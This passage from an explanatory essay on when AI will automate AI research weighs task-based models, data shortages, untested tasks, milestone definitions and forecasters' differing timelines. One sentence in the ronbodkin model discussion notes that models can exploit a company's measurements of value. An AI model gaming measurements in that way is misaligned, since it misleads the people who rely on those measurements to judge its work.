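A model could write up its discovery, but one paper is a poor substitute for thousands of varied examples, because today's models need far more examples than people do. AI companies could put effort into generating the examples, or find training methods that need fewer. Forethought calls this extra effort a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it. The tax and the difficulty of producing training data better than any human's would together probably make an AI-driven surge in software progress less than twice as long, though this estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. Because models may lack enough examples of new discoveries, people might return to some research tasks that AI had apparently taken over.

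### Doing without the weak tasks

AI companies need research results, but they don't have to get them the way people do now. Dropping a task, such as reading charts or writing summary memos, shortens the list of tasks left to automate just as much as automating it would.

Coey offers a simple model of the case where the weak task is still necessary. Output is the product of productivity on each task, and software assigns each task to the person or the AI, whichever does it better. Suppose a job has three tasks, and a person's productivity is 1 on each, while an AI's is 4, 4 and 0.1. The person alone produces 1, the AI alone produces 1.6, and the two together produce 16. The AI alone produces more than the person despite being ten times worse at the third task, but keeping the person on that task multiplies the AI's output by ten.

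Amdahl's law gives a different answer for the same numbers if productivity means speed. The person alone takes three units of time, the AI alone takes 10.5, and the two together take 1.5. Great strength at some tasks can make up for weakness at others in Coey's model, but not under Amdahl's law. AI research probably fits each model in part. Cheap, fast experiments let a laboratory try many mediocre ideas instead of a few good ones, so speed can partly replace judgement. This substitution works less well for very large training runs.

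Dividing the work between people and AI may also be difficult. Coey notes that some jobs are messy, so a company may have to give a whole bundle of tasks to one or the other. If each bundle mixes the tasks AI does best with those it does worst, much of the gain disappears. But Coey expects companies to redesign jobs to make them easier to divide, since they could earn a lot from it.

Narayanan doubts that this can remove people altogether. Responding to Anthropic's chart of how much work Claude leads, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. The precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan sees this human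 bottleneck as useful because it gives people regular chances to oversee the AI.

The precedent is good evidence that automating code is different from automating engineering. It is weaker evidence about how long the remaining work will last, since companies reached that point only recently. The argument also risks being circular, because whenever AI learns to do some of the work between tasks, someone can say that people must have understood that work well enough to specify it. The claim would be easier to test if laboratories tracked how many hours researchers spend on such work.

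### Turning AI labour on the remaining gaps

The calculations so far treat the doubling time as fixed. But AI that does most of AI research can also work on its own weaknesses. In the table, a skill with a two-minute horizon needed 4.1 years to reach 160 hours. If research on that skill went 6.9 times faster, as in the example with 5% human work, it would take about seven months. (Recent doubling times already include some help from AI, so multiplying them by its whole contribution would count part of it twice.)

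Forethought explains why AI research is a good place to try this. An AI company has several advantages that a company trying to automate nursing would lack. It can watch its models fail at a research task in its own offices, then have other models write demonstrations, tests and practice environments for that task. Its human experts can also help as long as they are still better at it than the models.

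Still, Forethought concedes that a lack of suitable data might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

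For an ordinary occupation, Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would yield about 300 years of experience. Decisions about research direction are harder to record in bulk, and examples with known outcomes are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 senior researchers each choose two major projects a year. Four months of recording would capture only about 67 choices, and most of their outcomes would still be unknown.

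ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a model of this disagreement with the help of Claude Fable 5.2. It splits research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose gains survive at large scale, which a laboratory can check fairly directly. The other is knowing whether a gain on the company's measurements reflects something of real value, which is hard to check because models can exploit the measurements and the real test comes in use. ronbodkin assumes that the first skill improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second by only 0.5.

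On these assumptions, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. If the second skill also improves by 3 standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027. A skill that improves at one-sixth of the rate delays the result by 20 months. This is much shorter than the 16-year delay in the earlier table because research speeds up within the model, so several years of progress at the 2025 pace fit into one calendar year. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the delay could be much longer if the real value were close to zero. But the model shows how one important skill could lag badly and the tail still be fairly short.

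### Tasks that nobody has tested

Every calculation from measured horizons leaves out the tasks nobody has measured, and AI may do worse on those. People choose benchmark tasks that are easy to score, and METR points out that they may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Both habits would make AI look closer to automating every task than it is.

METR did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. In Naam's comparisons, horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google were 33 to 41 times shorter than the benchmark estimates. If that ratio is constant and both horizons double every four months, the formula for dates puts real work about 20 to 21 months behind the benchmarks. If horizons in real work grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

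OpenAI's success rates imply that the 50% horizon on researchers' actual assignments rose from about 50 minutes in March 2026 to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 160 hours in another two and a half years. On METR's tasks, where the leading models can already do tasks that take about a working week, reaching 160 hours would take about seven months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting point. The OpenAI horizons are rough, so the growth rate could easily be too high or too low.

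Untested tasks aren't necessarily all harder than tested ones, since much office work is more routine than any benchmark. But for AI research, METR's results on designing evaluations support the worry that untested tasks are harder, and there is no measured rate of improvement on such work yet. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

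### Different finish lines

Forecasts of "automated AI research" often refer to different events. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the predicted time. Cotra measures automation by how much output would fall if people suddenly stopped working. Throughout history, output in every major sector would have fallen by 100%, because machines such as tractors still needed people to operate them.

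| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Adequacy (Cotra) | Without people, AI research still makes some progress |
| Human parity (Forethought) | AI alone makes about as much progress as people would without any AI developed after 2020 |
| Full automation (Cotra) | If the leading company fired all its technical staff, progress would slow by less than 25% |
| End of the residual tail | People do none of the tasks |

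People can remain very useful at the first two milestones. Forethought guesses that at human parity, AI and people together might make ten times as much progress as people alone, because their strengths differ. It expects AI at that point to be faster and more knowledgeable than people but worse at learning from few examples and applying what it learns to new situations. Cotra's "full automation" also permits some human work, because it uses a 25% threshold, which Cotra calls fairly arbitrary.

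The AI Futures Project forecasts another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In the three-task example, the company would already prefer the AI, which produces 1.6 against the person's 1, but would still gain tenfold by keeping the person as well. So reaching this milestone wouldn't by itself end the residual tail. The company would, however, no longer need people to make rapid progress, which may matter more for what happens next.

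### What forecasters expect, and why

METR wrote in July 2025 that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated, so researchers should find out which skills those are and how fast each is improving. This advice is compatible with the last tasks being automated either quickly or slowly. METR's later work inside Anthropic gives some support to the faster outcome. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

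Toner expects jaggedness to last because its sources differ so much. They include tasks that are hard to score, tasks that depend on unwritten context, and relationships that people build over years. She doesn't give a date. She objects to following a trend to its end point while ignoring what happens on the way, and would rather ask in what order abilities arrive and how far apart. She is also sceptical of the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could replace any employee who works from home. She suspects that less complete systems will already have transformed the workplace by the time it exists. In the meantime, combinations of people and AI may remain valuable for quite a long time. Progress in computer use since her 2025 talk shows that at least one of her examples, an AI that couldn't click properly, was short-lived. Her argument about relationships has not yet had a comparable test.

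Mollick, in One Useful Thing, expects progress to come in lurches. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the single problem that holds back everything else. Such a weakness can look permanent until a company fixes it. This resembles the example in which tasks share a cause. But he also says that every lurch so far has left new areas where people are needed, and that some bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's ability. Even if the search for drugs speeds up, recruiting and monitoring patients for clinical trials still takes time. AI research has fewer such delays, though large training runs also take time.

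The AI Futures Project gives much more definite dates. In its November 2026 update, all the contributors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

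Lifland and colleagues name METR's Anthropic assessment as the biggest single reason for the change. They calculate that it implies AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
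| Extending the speedup that workers report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's usefulness per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. If those months were unusual, their estimates would all be wrong. The method based on Anthropic's automation levels is especially likely to miss a long tail. The share of work that Claude leads can rise quickly while the easier categories are automated and then stall on the last few, and a curve fitted to the rapid rise would not predict the stall. Treating research taste as one quantity also hides the possibility, which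 ronbodkin explores, that one part of it lags behind the rest.

Lifland and colleagues have reasons to accept those risks. Their straight-line methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their forecasts could be too slow as well as too fast. They would most obviously be wrong about the last tasks if some necessary part of research judgement improved much more slowly than the rest. They acknowledge that they published quickly, that the modelling may contain errors and that they haven't settled why their earlier model failed. Their dates have moved repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating programming at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028.

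Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep finding much better ways to use a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He expects AI to automate the research process in about 2027 and thinks that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly".

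While at Epoch AI, Erdil discussed timelines in a podcast whose listed topics included several related to jaggedness, such as Moravec's paradox, the supply of data for training agents, and the difficulty of transferring skills between tasks. But in the November debate, Erdil predicted laundry-folding robots for 2027 and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam. Someone can therefore expect several well-known weaknesses to disappear soon and still, like Erdil, expect full automation to take more than a decade.

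In November, by contrast, Patel shortened an earlier forecast that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because 2027 is the date for AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers and 2040 is the date for full automation. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The two agreed that this difference is not huge and that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.
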